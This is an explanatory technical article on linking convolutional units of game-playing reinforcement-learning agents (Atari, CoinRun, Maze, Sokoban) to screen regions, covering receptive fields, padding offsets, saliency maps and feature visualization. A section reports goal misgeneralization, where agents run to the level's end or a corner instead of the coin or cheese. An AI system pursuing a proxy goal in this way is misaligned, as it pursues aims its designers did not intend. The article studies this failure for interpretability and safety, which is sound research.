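# Linking Convolutional Network Units to Spatial Input Regions in Game-Playing Agents

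## Convolutional game-playing agents and what their units can depend on

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that analyses an image by sliding small learned filters across it, layer after layer. Such networks can learn to play video games from the screen alone. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) presented one that took the picture from an Atari game as input and output a move, with the same design for seven games. It learned through reinforcement learning, in which the network plays, the game returns points, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent is the trained network together with the rule that turns its output into moves.

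A convolutional game-playing agent computes thousands of intermediate numbers between receiving the pixels and choosing a move, and no programmer assigned meanings to them. Linking one of these numbers to the screen means finding which region of the image, and which object there, it depends on. Researchers want these links so they can learn which objects an agent detects and which it steers towards, and predict when it will fail.

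### From pixels to a move

One example is the 2015 version of the Atari network, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes layer by layer. Before the screen reaches the network, preprocessing converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 84×84 pixels and stacks the last four frames, because a single frame would not show which way the ball in Pong is moving. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) attribute the square shape to the graphics-card software of the time, which expected square images.

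The first layer has 32 filters. Each is a block of weights that covers 8×8 pixels in all four frames, 256 weights in total. The network places the filter over a corner of the image, multiplies every pixel by the weight that lies on it, adds up the products and a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the sum. For filter *k* at row *i* and column *j* the result is

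$$a_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c,u,v} w_k(c,u,v)\,x_c(4i+u,\;4j+v)\Big)$$

where *x* holds the pixels of frame *c*, *w* the filter's weights and *b* its constant, while *u* and *v* run over the filter's eight rows and eight columns. A side of 84 pixels has room for (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions, so every filter produces a 20×20 grid of numbers. That grid is a *channel*. A single cell of it, one filter at one position, is a *unit*, and the values of the whole channel for one game image, laid out as a picture, are its *activation map*.

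The second layer takes the 32 channels as its input. Its 64 filters, each 4×4 and moving two cells at a time, produce 64 channels of 9×9 units, and the third layer reduces these to 64 channels of 7×7. Many other networks shrink their grids by pooling, which merges each small block of neighbouring units into one number, such as the largest. After the last convolution, the network flattens its 64 grids into a single list of 3,136 numbers, as the code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. The list feeds a dense layer of 512 units, each with its own weight for every number in the list, and a final dense layer outputs one number per action.

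The meaning of the network's outputs depends on the training method. The Atari network is a deep Q-network, or DQN. It outputs a Q-value for each action, which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now. The agent picks the action with the largest Q-value, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. Actor-critic agents instead output a policy and a value. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the usual definitions, in which the policy assigns a probability to each action in the current state and the value estimates the total future reward if the agent follows that policy from then on. Distant rewards normally count for less in these totals. With the discount of 0.999 per time step common for CoinRun, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 90% of its full amount.

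### The agents and their games

Researchers who study the link between units and the screen often use the same few agents. Besides Atari games, these agents play CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin; Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese; Heist, in which the player collects up to three coloured keys and opens the matching locks to reach a gem; and Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Maze and Heist come from Procgen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Procgen also includes a version of CoinRun that differs slightly from the original.

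| Game | Input | Network | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games (DQN) | 84×84, grey, last four frames | 3 convolutional layers, then dense layers | Q-learning |
| CoinRun | 64×64, colour, one frame | 5 convolutional layers, then dense layers | PPO, about 2 billion steps |
| Maze | 64×64, colour, one frame | 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million parameters | PPO, 200 million steps on 100,000 levels |
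| Heist | 64×64, colour | 5 convolutional layers, then dense layers | PPO, about 800 million steps on unlimited levels |
| Sokoban (DRC(3,3)) | 10×10, colour, one pixel per square | 3 recurrent convolutional layers, run three times per move | IMPALA, 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels |

PPO (proximal policy optimization) and IMPALA are both actor-critic methods, but IMPALA is also the name of an image-processing network. *IMPALA* (2018) introduced both the training method, in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner, and the network, known as the Impala encoder, which is now widely used with other training methods. The encoder has three stages, each with one convolution, a pooling step that halves the grid, and two residual blocks. Each residual block is a pair of convolutions whose output is added to the block's input, so the encoder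 has 15 convolutions in total. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train the Maze agent, which has this encoder, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later studied its internal workings in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

The small CoinRun network is a simplified version of the IMPALA network, with fewer convolutions and no residual connections to make its channels easier to interpret. It has no memory and receives only one frame at a time, so the game draws the player's speed as two grey squares in the top left corner. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes the Heist agent, which follows the same simplified design. The Sokoban agent was trained with the IMPALA method but has a different network,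 with grids of memory that persist from one move to the next.

### Why channels keep a layout and dense layers lose it

A filter has the same weights at every position, so when a pattern moves across the screen, the response to it moves across the channel. An activation map therefore often looks like a coarse picture of the screen, with the top left of the grid corresponding to the top left of the image. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes convolutional networks as shift-invariant feature recognisers, but only the recognition is invariant, not the location of the response.

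A layer's spatial resolution depends on the strides and pooling up to that point. In the last convolutional layer of the Atari network, neighbouring units sit eight screen pixels apart, so a ball that moves three pixels may change a unit's value without changing which unit responds. Halfway through the Maze agent, each channel has 16×16 units for a 64×64 image. Units are easy to match to locations in the Sokoban agent because each channel has one unit for each square of the board.

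Training does not force a unit to represent the part of the input that matches its position. A unit deep in a network receives input from a wide area, so it can hold information about something far away or about the whole scene. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found four channels in the Sokoban agent, one for each direction, that represent the agent's next move at every square at once. Although these channels are laid out as grids, a unit's position in them does not indicate a location on the board.

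A dense layer has no grid. Each unit has a separate weight for every unit of every channel below it, and the order of the dense units is arbitrary, so shuffling them together with their weights doesn't change how the network plays. A dense unit can still carry information about position, since it can weight the left of the screen differently from the right, but its place in the layer doesn't correspond to a place on the screen. Most of the Atari network's weights are the 1.6 million between the unrolled list and the 512 dense units, about twenty times as many as in its three convolutional layers combined.

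The Sokoban agent's convolutional layers can run on a board of any size, but its dense layers work only on the 10×10 board used in training, because each of their weights is tied to a particular square. Taufeeque and colleagues recount that *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) replaced the dense layers, which have about 800,000 parameters, with a simple classifier of 135 parameters. The classifier matched the next action 77.9% of the time and allowed the rest of the network to work on boards two to three times larger in area.

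Some newer networks average each channel over the whole grid before the dense layers, keeping only one number per channel. Trumpp and colleagues point out that this removes all coordinates. On Procgen games, this design still outperformed the Impala encoder by 28% when each ran under its best conditions. Presumably the channels themselves then encode facts such as "enemy to the right of the player", and for such a channel, where the activity occurs on the grid would matter less than how much there is.

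### Why the link matters

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent, a larger network than the five-convolution one, learned to finish these levels competently. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue a different goal. An independent replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gave the same result, and also showed that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

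"Go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward as long as the coin is at the right, so the training score didn't show which one the agent had learned. Watching the agent in new levels helps only partly. The Maze agent was trained with the cheese always in the top right corner region, and in new mazes it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues predicted which it would do from three distances in the maze and were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. This left much of its behavior unexplained, so they looked inside the network and identified eleven channels whose activity depends on where the cheese is.

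### Four questions about a coin channel

Suppose a researcher notices that one channel of a CoinRun agent is active wherever a coin is on the screen, and labels it a coin detector. This label combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A convolutional network's filter sizes, strides and pooling determine, before any training, which pixels can reach a unit. These pixels make up the unit's *receptive field*. A coin can affect the unit directly only if it lies inside this field, and even then it may have no effect. In the last layers of the Impala encoder, the field is wider than a 64-pixel screen, so the architecture rules out almost none of the pixels. The Sokoban agent's architecture restricts its units even less, because it pools its channels over the whole board and feeds the result back in at the next time step.

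To test for association, a researcher collects a few thousand frames of play and checks whether the channel is active when a coin is present and quiet when it is not. In ordinary CoinRun levels, a channel that responded to the end wall would pass this check almost as well, because the coin and the wall appear together. Collecting more frames from the same levels would not distinguish the two. A unit's activation can even vary with the coin when the coin is outside its receptive field, if the unit responds to something inside the field that tends to accompany coins.

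Testing what causes a channel to activate requires changing the screen. A researcher can erase the coin and leave the wall, then erase the wall and leave the coin, and check which edit stops the channel from activating. If only erasing the coin does, the activation depended on the coin's pixels in that image. The test doesn't show whether any round yellow shape would have worked as well. The edit itself may also have affected the result, because it may produce an image unlike anything in training.

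A channel's use is what the rest of the network does with it. A channel may respond only to coins while later layers give it hardly any weight. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent's value output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. If that agent has a coin channel, the channel has little influence on the value. The comparison does not show whether the agent has such a channel, because it altered the image and measured only the output. A direct test of use must alter the channel itself, for example by setting it to zero (*ablation*).

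If changing a pixel changes a unit, the wiring must connect them, but a connection does not imply an effect. A strong association between a unit and a feature also does not imply that the agent uses the unit to represent that feature. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that earlier classifiers, trained to read a Sokoban agent's plan from its activations, gave weight both to channels that carry the plan and to channels that merely correlate with it.

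### Maps for a unit and maps for the output

Researchers often present their answers as a *saliency map*, a heat map over the screen that marks how much each pixel or region matters to a chosen quantity in the network. If that quantity is a unit's activation, the map gives evidence about what the unit responds to. A map for the network's output, either the value or the score of one action, combines the effects of every unit along every route through the network. The coin could stand out in an output map because many channels each contribute a little, even though no single channel detects coins. It could also be missing from that map if a channel detects coins but the output doesn't depend on it.

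Langosco and colleagues made output maps for their CoinRun agent by calculating how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the value, then blurring the result. The end wall showed up at least as strongly as the coin. The signs were hard to interpret, with deadly buzzsaws sometimes appearing to raise the value, so the team used only the magnitudes. From the maps, they concluded only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, which might still matter somewhat. Their comparison of images with and without a coin is better evidence on that point.

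An agent with several outputs has several output maps, which can disagree. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the value was highest just before the wall, but the policy took the agent through the wall all 114 times it got there. A map of the value would therefore have predicted the agent's movement poorly.

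## Mapping a unit's position to a region of the screen

To draw a unit's activation on the game image, a researcher has to decide where it belongs. A common shortcut is to stretch the channel's grid until it covers the screen. This works well for some agents, but in the standard Atari network it can misplace an object by a seventh of the screen's width. A more careful method is to calculate the size and location of each unit's receptive field.

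### The size and spacing of receptive fields

Along one side of the image, two numbers describe the fields of a layer: the width *r* of each field in pixels, and the distance *j* in pixels between the fields of neighbouring units. For the image itself both equal 1. A new layer with filters *k* units wide and a stride of *s* changes them to

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (k-1)\,j, \qquad j_{\text{new}} = j\,s$$

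The filter takes input from *k* neighbouring units. The first covers *r* pixels, and each of the other *k* − 1 extends the field by *j* pixels. When the filter moves *s* units, its field moves *s* × *j* pixels. The same rule applies to pooling, with *k* as the width of the pooled block.

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) works in the other direction, from a unit back to the image, and reduces the calculation to one sum over the layers:

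$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Each filter widens the receptive field by its width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides in all earlier layers. A 3×3 filter late in a network can therefore widen the field more than an 8×8 filter at the start.

For example, the first layer of the standard Atari network has filters 8 wide with a stride of 4, so *r* = 8 and *j* = 4. The second layer (4 wide, stride 2) gives *r* = 8 + 3×4 = 20 and *j* = 8. The third (3 wide, stride 1) gives *r* = 20 + 2×8 = 36 and leaves *j* at 8. Each unit in the last convolutional layer can therefore depend on a 36×36 square, about 18% of the screen's area. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists the same layers and specifies no padding. The numbers fit the input's width, since seven fields, each 36 pixels wide and starting 8 pixels apart, span exactly 6×8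 + 36 = 84 pixels. They also apply to many other Atari agents, because researchers still reuse this design. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which is about defending agents against hidden backdoors, has the same three layers.

The CoinRun agent starts with a 7×7 convolution, a 2×2 pooling step and two 5×5 convolutions, layers 2a and 2b. Over these four steps, a unit's receptive field grows from 7 pixels wide to 8, 16 and finally 24. From the pooling step through layer 2b, the fields of neighboring units are 2 pixels apart. The agent's channels are easiest to match to objects in layer 2b. Its two remaining convolutions have fields 42 and 78 pixels wide, the second of which is wider than the 64-pixel screen.

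In the Maze agent, Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels after the first residual block of the encoder's second stage. Every convolution up to that point is 3 wide with a stride of 1, and every pooling step is 3 wide with a stride of 2. The first convolution and pooling step bring the receptive field to 5 pixels wide and the spacing between neighboring units to 2 pixels. The four convolutions in the first stage's residual blocks add 4 pixels each, bringing the field to 21. The second stage's convolution and pooling step bring the field to 29 and the spacing to 4, and the two convolutions in the residual block add 8 each. The final receptive field is 45 pixels wide on a screen 64 pixels wide.

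The same calculation for the whole encoder gives 141 pixels, which matches the figure Trumpp and colleagues publish. This match also confirms the pooling width, since 2×2 pooling would give 134 pixels.

Each residual block adds its input to the output of its convolutions, so information can also bypass those convolutions. A unit's activation therefore mixes information from several nested fields. In the Maze agent, the 45-pixel field is the widest of these, while the route that skips all three residual blocks covers only 13 pixels.

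*What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) describes the *projective field*, the set of units that a given input can influence. A pixel in the middle of the Atari screen lies within the receptive fields of 16 to 25 of the 49 units in each channel of the last layer, while a corner pixel lies within the receptive field of only one. In the Maze agent's cheese layer, a central pixel can influence up to 144 of a channel's 256 units. A single small object can therefore activate a whole patch of units, and the size of the patch is a poor indicator of the object's size.

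### How padding sets the location

Many layers surround their input with a border of zeros, called padding, to stop the grid from shrinking. Padding leaves *r* and *j* unchanged but moves the fields. If a layer adds *p* zeros before the first unit, the field of unit 0 starts *p* times *j* pixels earlier. Call the accumulated total *P*. Counting units from 0, unit *i* then has a field that starts at pixel *ij* − *P* and has its centre at

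$$c_i = i\,j - P + \frac{r-1}{2}$$

The CoinRun agent must have padding, because otherwise the grid would shrink to 3×3 before the last convolution, which is too small for a 5×5 filter. The table assumes equal padding on both sides of each padded layer in the CoinRun and Maze agents.

| Layer | Field width | Spacing | Grid | Centre of unit *i*'s field | Units with no padding in their field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
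| Atari network, last convolution | 36 of 84 pixels | 8 | 7×7 | 8*i* + 17.5 | 49 of 49 |
| CoinRun agent, layer 2b | 24 of 64 pixels | 2 | 32×32 | 2*i* + 0.5 | 400 of 1,024 |
| Maze agent, cheese layer | 45 of 64 pixels | 4 | 16×16 | 4*i* | 25 of 256 |

Software libraries differ in how they divide an odd amount of padding. If the Maze agent's pooling steps padded only the right and bottom, the centres would lie at 4*i* + 3, more than one maze square away from the values in the table. Anyone who needs that precision has to check the code as well as the list of layers.

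### What goes wrong when a grid is stretched

Stretching the Atari network's 7×7 grid over 84 pixels gives each unit a block 12 pixels wide, although the units' receptive fields are spaced only 8 pixels apart. The middle unit's block is centred on its receptive field. The top-left unit's block is centred at pixel 5.5 in each direction, while its receptive field is centred at pixel 17.5, so its activity appears on the heat map 12 pixels too far left and 12 pixels too high.

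Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, give a general formula for this displacement. For an image of width *W* and a filter of width *L* and stride *S*, a point *l* pixels from the left edge of unit *m*'s window is displaced by

$$D = mS\left(1-\frac{1}{1+\frac{S-L}{W}}\right) + l\left(1-\frac{S}{L}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\frac{S-L}{W}}\right)$$

The formula is for a single convolution, but the three unpadded Atari layers have the same geometry as one filter with *L* = 36 and *S* = 8, so it reduces to *D* = ⅔*l* − 4*m*. For the centre of the window, the error is 12 pixels at one edge of the screen, zero in the middle and 12 pixels in the opposite direction at the other edge. Drawing each activation at the centre of its field removes this error but can't show which part of the 36-pixel field the unit responded to.

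Stretching works for layer 2b of the CoinRun agent because each unit's block of two pixels is centred on the unit's receptive field. In the Maze agent, the centres of the block and the field are 1.5 pixels apart.

Resolution also limits the mapping in the Maze agent. The maze is 25 squares wide and the channel is 16 units wide, so each unit corresponds to about 1.6 squares in each direction, or 2.4 squares in area. Mini and colleagues convert between the two grids by linear scaling, so the unit in column 8 covers half of maze column 12, all of column 13 and a small part of column 14. One unit's position therefore cannot identify a single square, which also limited how precisely they could choose a destination when they steered the agent by changing one activation. Several units together can be more precise, because cheese between two units may activate both.

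One of their experiments suggests how precisely the layer represents location. They recorded the layer's activations in one maze with and without the cheese and took the difference. Subtracting this difference from the activations in another maze often made the agent ignore the cheese there, but only if that cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first maze. Two squares are about 5 pixels, slightly more than the spacing between units. This result came from inspecting individual mazes rather than systematic measurement.

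Two display details can cause larger errors than any of this. Some mazes are smaller than 25×25 and are surrounded by padding squares. The paper's pictures crop out this padding, but the network receives the full grid. The paper's maze coordinates also start at the bottom left, while image rows are normally counted from the top.

### The effective receptive field

A pixel at the edge of a receptive field usually has much less influence than one at the centre, because fewer routes through the network connect it to the unit. Along one axis in the Atari network, an edge pixel has one route to a last-layer unit, while each of the 12 central pixels has four. In two dimensions, a corner pixel has one route and a central pixel has 16, so the central pixel would have 16 times the influence if all the weights were equal.

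In 2016, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* introduced a name for the region that matters in practice. It showed that influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve and that the effective field occupies only a fraction of the full one. That work came out of research on image recognition rather than game-playing agents, but the counting argument carries over. With equal weights and no skip connections, the spread of influence along one axis has the variance

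$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{l} j_l^{\,2}\,\frac{k_l^{2}-1}{12}$$

where *j<sub>l</sub>* is the spacing of the units that layer *l* reads. About 95% of the influence then comes from a band 4σ wide.

| Layer | Full field | Band with about 95% of the influence, if weights were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Atari network, last convolution | 36 pixels | 33 pixels |
| Maze agent, cheese layer | 45 pixels | 25 pixels |
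| Whole Impala encoder | 141 pixels | 63 pixels |

The Maze layer probably depends on a smaller region than the Atari layer does, despite its larger receptive field. Skip connections should shrink that region further. These are only estimates from the architecture, but training can make them wrong by putting large weights on the few paths that connect a unit to a useful distant cue. A researcher can measure a trained unit's effective receptive field by calculating how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the unit's activation, then averaging the size of that effect over many game images.

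Trumpp and colleagues trained agents on Procgen games drawn at resolutions from 48×48 to 112×112 and mapped how sensitive the policy's output, rather than a single unit, was to each pixel. At higher resolutions, the sensitivity was more concentrated on important objects. A fixed receptive field of 141 pixels also becomes smaller relative to the image, going from 220% of its width at 64 pixels to about 125% at 112. But the images also contain more detail at 112 pixels, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of field size.

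### How borders reveal absolute position

A filter has the same weights everywhere, so a unit in the interior of an image receives no direct information about its position, but zero padding provides some near the border. Suppose a filter adds up the brightness of a 3×3 area on an evenly grey screen. In the interior it adds nine grey pixels, at an edge six grey pixels and three zeros, and in a corner four grey pixels and five zeros. Its output is lower at the border, and the next layer can use that difference to detect the border. Each later layer can carry the signal further inwards.

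In the Maze agent's cheese layer, only 25 of the 256 units per channel have a receptive field that includes no padding, so the other 231 could receive some information about their absolute position. This information might help an agent that tends to head for the top right corner, but the count doesn't show whether the agent uses it. In layer 2b of the CoinRun agent, one combination of channels does respond to the top and right edges of the screen.

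The Atari network has no padding, but fixed scenery, such as a score display or a wall that never moves, can also reveal a unit's position when it falls inside the unit's receptive field. The Sokoban agent's input has even more position cues. Its levels always have walls around the edge, and its designers added a channel with ones along the boundary and zeros inside.

Because training can make a unit's activation depend on its location, the same channel can carry different information in different places, some of which may be unrelated to what is on those squares. Taufeeque and colleagues noted a Sokoban channel whose activation on the outer walls rises steadily as the agent plays, as a timer would. They suspected that one square in another channel tracks either elapsed time or the value of the position.

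### Shifted channels in the Sokoban agent

When Taufeeque and colleagues displayed the Sokoban agent's channels, many didn't line up with the level. The activity had the right shape but appeared a square or more away from where it belonged. This happened even though the agent should be the easiest case for matching units to locations, since its input has one pixel for each square of the board and each channel has one unit per square.

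To find these spatial offsets, they described each square of the board with 17 features. Five describe the current position: the agent, floor, boxes on targets, boxes off targets and empty targets. The other twelve describe moves that the agent or a box will make. For each of the 96 memory channels, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the activation at a square from that square's features. They repeated the fit with the features shifted by every combination of −2 to 2 squares vertically and horizontally, for a total of 25 regressions per channel, and kept the shift with the smallest error. The offsets they published break down as follows.

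| Where the activity appears | Channels |
|---|---|
| On the correct square | 25 |
| One square up | 30 |
| One square left | 18 |
| One square up and one left | 21 |
| Two squares up and one left | 1 |
| One square down | 1 |

Nearly three quarters of the channels are misaligned. On a board with an 8×8 playable area, a shift of one square can move a box's activity onto a neighbouring wall. The channel pictures in the paper are already corrected for this shift, so they look better aligned than the raw activations.

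The shifts probably come from the encoder, the part of the network that processes the image before the memory layers. It has two convolutions with 4×4 filters. A filter of even width has no central cell, and keeping the grid the same size takes three rows and three columns of padding, with one on one side and two on the other. If the single row is at the top and the single column is at the left, the centre of each unit's field moves half a square down and to the right in each layer, or one full square after both. The unit whose field is centred on a box is then one square up and to the left of it, which matches the direction of almost all the shifts. Padding alone can't explain why the channels differ from one another. Those differences presumably arise in training, because the 3×3 filters in later layers can undo a one-square shift, so the shift doesn't harm the agent's performance.

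The authors inspected every channel by hand and judged all 96 offsets correct, but some are better supported than others. For one channel, the correlation between predicted and actual activation is 99%, so its offset is hardly in doubt. For another it is only 9%, and the best of 25 poor fits is weak evidence of alignment. The authors' informal notes also differ from the fitted offsets in a few places. For example, one channel that tracks boxes moving right is "1sq left" in the notes but one square up in the list of fitted offsets.

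Channels for future moves are ambiguous in another way. When a box moves right, it enters the square one to the right of the square it leaves, so a channel that marks the departure square with a shift of one to the right is identical to a channel that marks the arrival square with no shift. The regression yields a single shift only because the researchers chose in advance to label the departure square.

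The offsets also matter for interpreting weights, so Taufeeque and colleagues centred each filter by the relative offset of the two channels it connects before comparing filters. They searched over possible offsets again when they automatically labelled channels in four more independently trained networks.

### How distant squares reach a unit

The Sokoban agent's memory layers have 3×3 filters, so information can move only one square per convolution. The agent runs three of these layers three times before every move, for a total of nine convolutions in sequence. Together with the encoder's 7×7 receptive field, these give each unit a receptive field 25 squares wide by the end of a single move, enough to cover the whole 10×10 board. Activations also carry over from one move to the next, so a unit can depend on earlier screens as well as the current one.

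Information can also cross the board faster through a mechanism called *pool-and-inject*. After each step, the network takes the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds a weighted combination of the two back into its layers. A change on one square can therefore affect the input to every unit, including distant ones. Pooling discards the location of the change, so a unit that responds to the pooled signal may show that a box is somewhere on the board without showing where. The four channels that hold the agent's next move at every square depend on this kind of pooling.

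On larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's effective reach was shorter than its wiring allows. In a 20×20 level, the activations that represent planned box movements extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps, although four steps allow 36 convolutions in sequence. In a 40×40 level, the planned path faded out after 10 to 15 squares. The strength of the learned weights was part of the reason. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 strengthened the long paths and let the agent solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide instead of 15.

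### Reading location directly from the Sokoban encoder

The encoder has an unusual property that makes its spatial connections readable. Neither of its convolutions has a nonlinearity, meaning a step such as setting negative results to zero. Two linear convolutions in a row are equivalent to one larger convolution, and the filters that carry the encoder's output into the memory layers are linear up to the point where they join other signals. Taufeeque and colleagues merged all three into one filter:

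$$A = W_{\text{gate}}\,W_{E_2}\,W_{E_1}$$

Here *W*<sub>E1</sub> and *W*<sub>E2</sub> are the encoder's two sets of filters, and *W*<sub>gate</sub> connects the encoder to a gate, a set of channels that controls what the memory stores or passes on. The widths 4, 4 and 3 combine to give a width of 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 9, so every gate channel has one 9×9 filter for each of the image's three colours. The equivalence fails near the edges, where the padding between layers adds zeros that a single large filter would not reproduce.

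Merging also removes an obstacle to interpretation. The channels between two linear layers can be mixed in any reversible way, and the output will stay the same if the next layer undoes the mixing, so a single encoder channel needn't mean anything. The combined filter doesn't depend on which mixture training produced.

The combined filters are easy to read because Sokoban's colours correspond to objects. Green marks the agent, red marks targets, brown marks boxes, and blue is high only on empty squares. A green weight three squares to the left of the filter's centre means that an agent there affects the gate. Some filters detect the agent or a target on one square, and others respond when it is several squares away in a particular direction. The filters for box-movement channels add activity ahead of a box, in the channel's direction, and behind a target. The agent builds its plan from these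 starting points.

Unlike an activation map, a combined filter shows the exact effect of each location without example images. However, it describes only the direct path from the current screen, not input from memory, neighbouring layers or pooling. The method also doesn't extend to the deeper layers of the Atari network, because the network sets negative values to zero after every convolution. Merging its layers into a single filter would give a wrong result wherever a unit had been set to zero.

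### Networks designed to keep the layout

Pham and Cangelosi changed the network to make the correspondence simpler. They set the stride equal to the filter width, so neighbouring filters never overlap and *r* equals *j* at every layer in the recurrences. Within each channel, every unit has its own block of pixels, the blocks tile the image exactly, and stretching the grid back over the screen produces no displacement.

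The network first applies these non-overlapping convolutions, then calculates an attention weight for each location. The weights add up to one and multiply the features at their locations, so a location with a weight near zero has little effect on later layers. The weights can be stretched over the screen to form a map of where the agent takes its information from. Later layers use ordinary overlapping convolutions, which learn more efficiently, so the exact correspondence between units and screen regions holds only up to and including the attention map.

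Pham and Cangelosi trained the design on 57 Atari games for 50 million frames and compared it with three alternatives. Scores are relative to human players.

| Network | First summary score | Second summary score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 922% | 140% |
| Overlapping convolutions with attention | 955% | 146% |
| Non-overlapping convolutions only | 896% | 134% |
| Non-overlapping, then overlapping convolutions | 944% | 157% |

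The paper calls the first score the median and the second the mean, but the labels are probably swapped, since a few games with very high scores normally pull the mean far above the median. Either way, using only non-overlapping convolutions lowered performance slightly, and adding overlapping ones afterwards recovered the loss. The paper attributes the drop to a loss of parameter sharing, which is doubtful because each filter still has the same weights in every block. A simpler possible explanation is that an object crossing the boundary between two blocks gets cut in half.

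The paper reports clear and accurate attention maps in all 57 games, while maps from an overlapping version showed blurred or displaced objects. This was judged by eye, and the distance between objects and attention wasn't measured. The maps did become blurred when an agent settled into doing nothing, as happened in some runs of Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge.

Their comparison with an earlier attention-based agent suggests that stretching isn't the only cause of displacement. In Space Invaders, one of that agent's attention maps was shifted to the top left of the enemies and another to the bottom left. Both maps have the same geometry, so geometry alone can't explain shifts in different directions. More likely, the agent learned to detect the enemies from different parts of the receptive field, much as the Sokoban agent learned different offsets for different channels. With non-overlapping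 blocks, a learned shift can't be larger than the block.

A less drastic option is to increase the image resolution. Neighbouring units in the last layer of Trumpp and colleagues' encoder are always 8 input pixels apart, so enlarging the image from 64 to 112 pixels per side increases the grid from 8×8 to 14×14, and each unit covers a smaller part of the scene. The receptive fields still overlap heavily.

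## Finding the screen patches that activate a channel most

A unit's receptive field limits what can activate it, and training determines which patterns within that field do. To find these patterns, researchers commonly either compute an artificial image that activates the channel as strongly as possible, or search recorded play for the moments when the channel was most active and cut out the part of the screen inside the active unit's receptive field. The first method has given poor results in most game-playing agents, so the labels for their channels come mainly from the second.

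### Optimising an image from noise

The first method is called *feature visualization* or activation maximization. It starts with an image of random noise. The researcher picks a unit, calculates how a small change in each pixel would change the unit's activation, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_k(i,j)}{\partial x}$$

Here *η* is the size of the step. After many repetitions, the image should contain the pattern that the unit responds to most.

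The image that activates a first-layer unit most can be computed directly from the unit's weights, without a search. The activation is a weighted sum of pixel values, so this image has each colour value at its maximum where the weight is positive and at its minimum where the weight is negative. It shows the filter in at most eight extreme colours, such as pure red, cyan or black.

The developers of the CoinRun agent got usable images for its first layer but only shapeless clouds of colour for layer 2b. The same procedure gave clear patterns in GoogLeNet, a network trained to classify photographs. The developers then tried a series of fixes.

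| Remedy | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Shifting the image at random between steps, by larger or smaller amounts | To favour patterns that don't depend on exact pixel positions |
| Penalising strong activations in the first layer | To discourage extreme colours |
| Maximising similarity to the activations of a real frame, or maximising a combination of channels | To give the optimisation an easier target |
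| Retraining the agent with randomly generated sprites (the small pictures the game uses for objects) | To widen the range of images seen in training |
| Adding noise to the training images, either separately for each pixel or in smooth patches | The same |
| Training briefly on images altered to mislead the network | The same |

The colour penalty shrank the area of extreme colours, but nothing made the images easier to interpret. Rotating and resizing the image, which helps with photographs, suits CoinRun less well because the game's screens never appear rotated or enlarged.

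The developers' explanation is that CoinRun demands little vision. The game draws its objects from a small set of pictures, so an agent can recognise a coin from a few pixels in the right arrangement. This shortcut works on the game's own screens, but optimisation soon produces images unlike them, and there the shortcut can respond to almost anything. The random sprites didn't help, as they should have if a lack of visual variety were the whole problem, perhaps because small pixel patterns were still enough to win. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it.

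Atari agents have the same difficulty. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) tried to generate images that maximise the outputs of a DQN agent. They added blurring, shifts, rotations, resizing, cropping and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. The images produced high outputs but still looked nothing like the game.

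The method sometimes works. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo*, optimised images for agents trained on the submarine game Seaquest. The image for one output of Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, contained submarine shapes and the seabed. The image for the Q-values of an ordinary DQN agent contained nothing recognisable. The two agents have the same convolutional design, so the architecture alone can't account for the difference. The outputs also measure different things, since the Rainbow output is the probability of a low reward rather than a Q-value.

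### Keeping the optimised image close to the game

One remedy is to optimise a compressed description of the image instead of its pixels. Rupprecht and colleagues trained a second network, a generator, on 10,000 game frames to compress each frame to 100 numbers and redraw it from them. They then optimised those numbers, so every image they tried was one the generator could draw.

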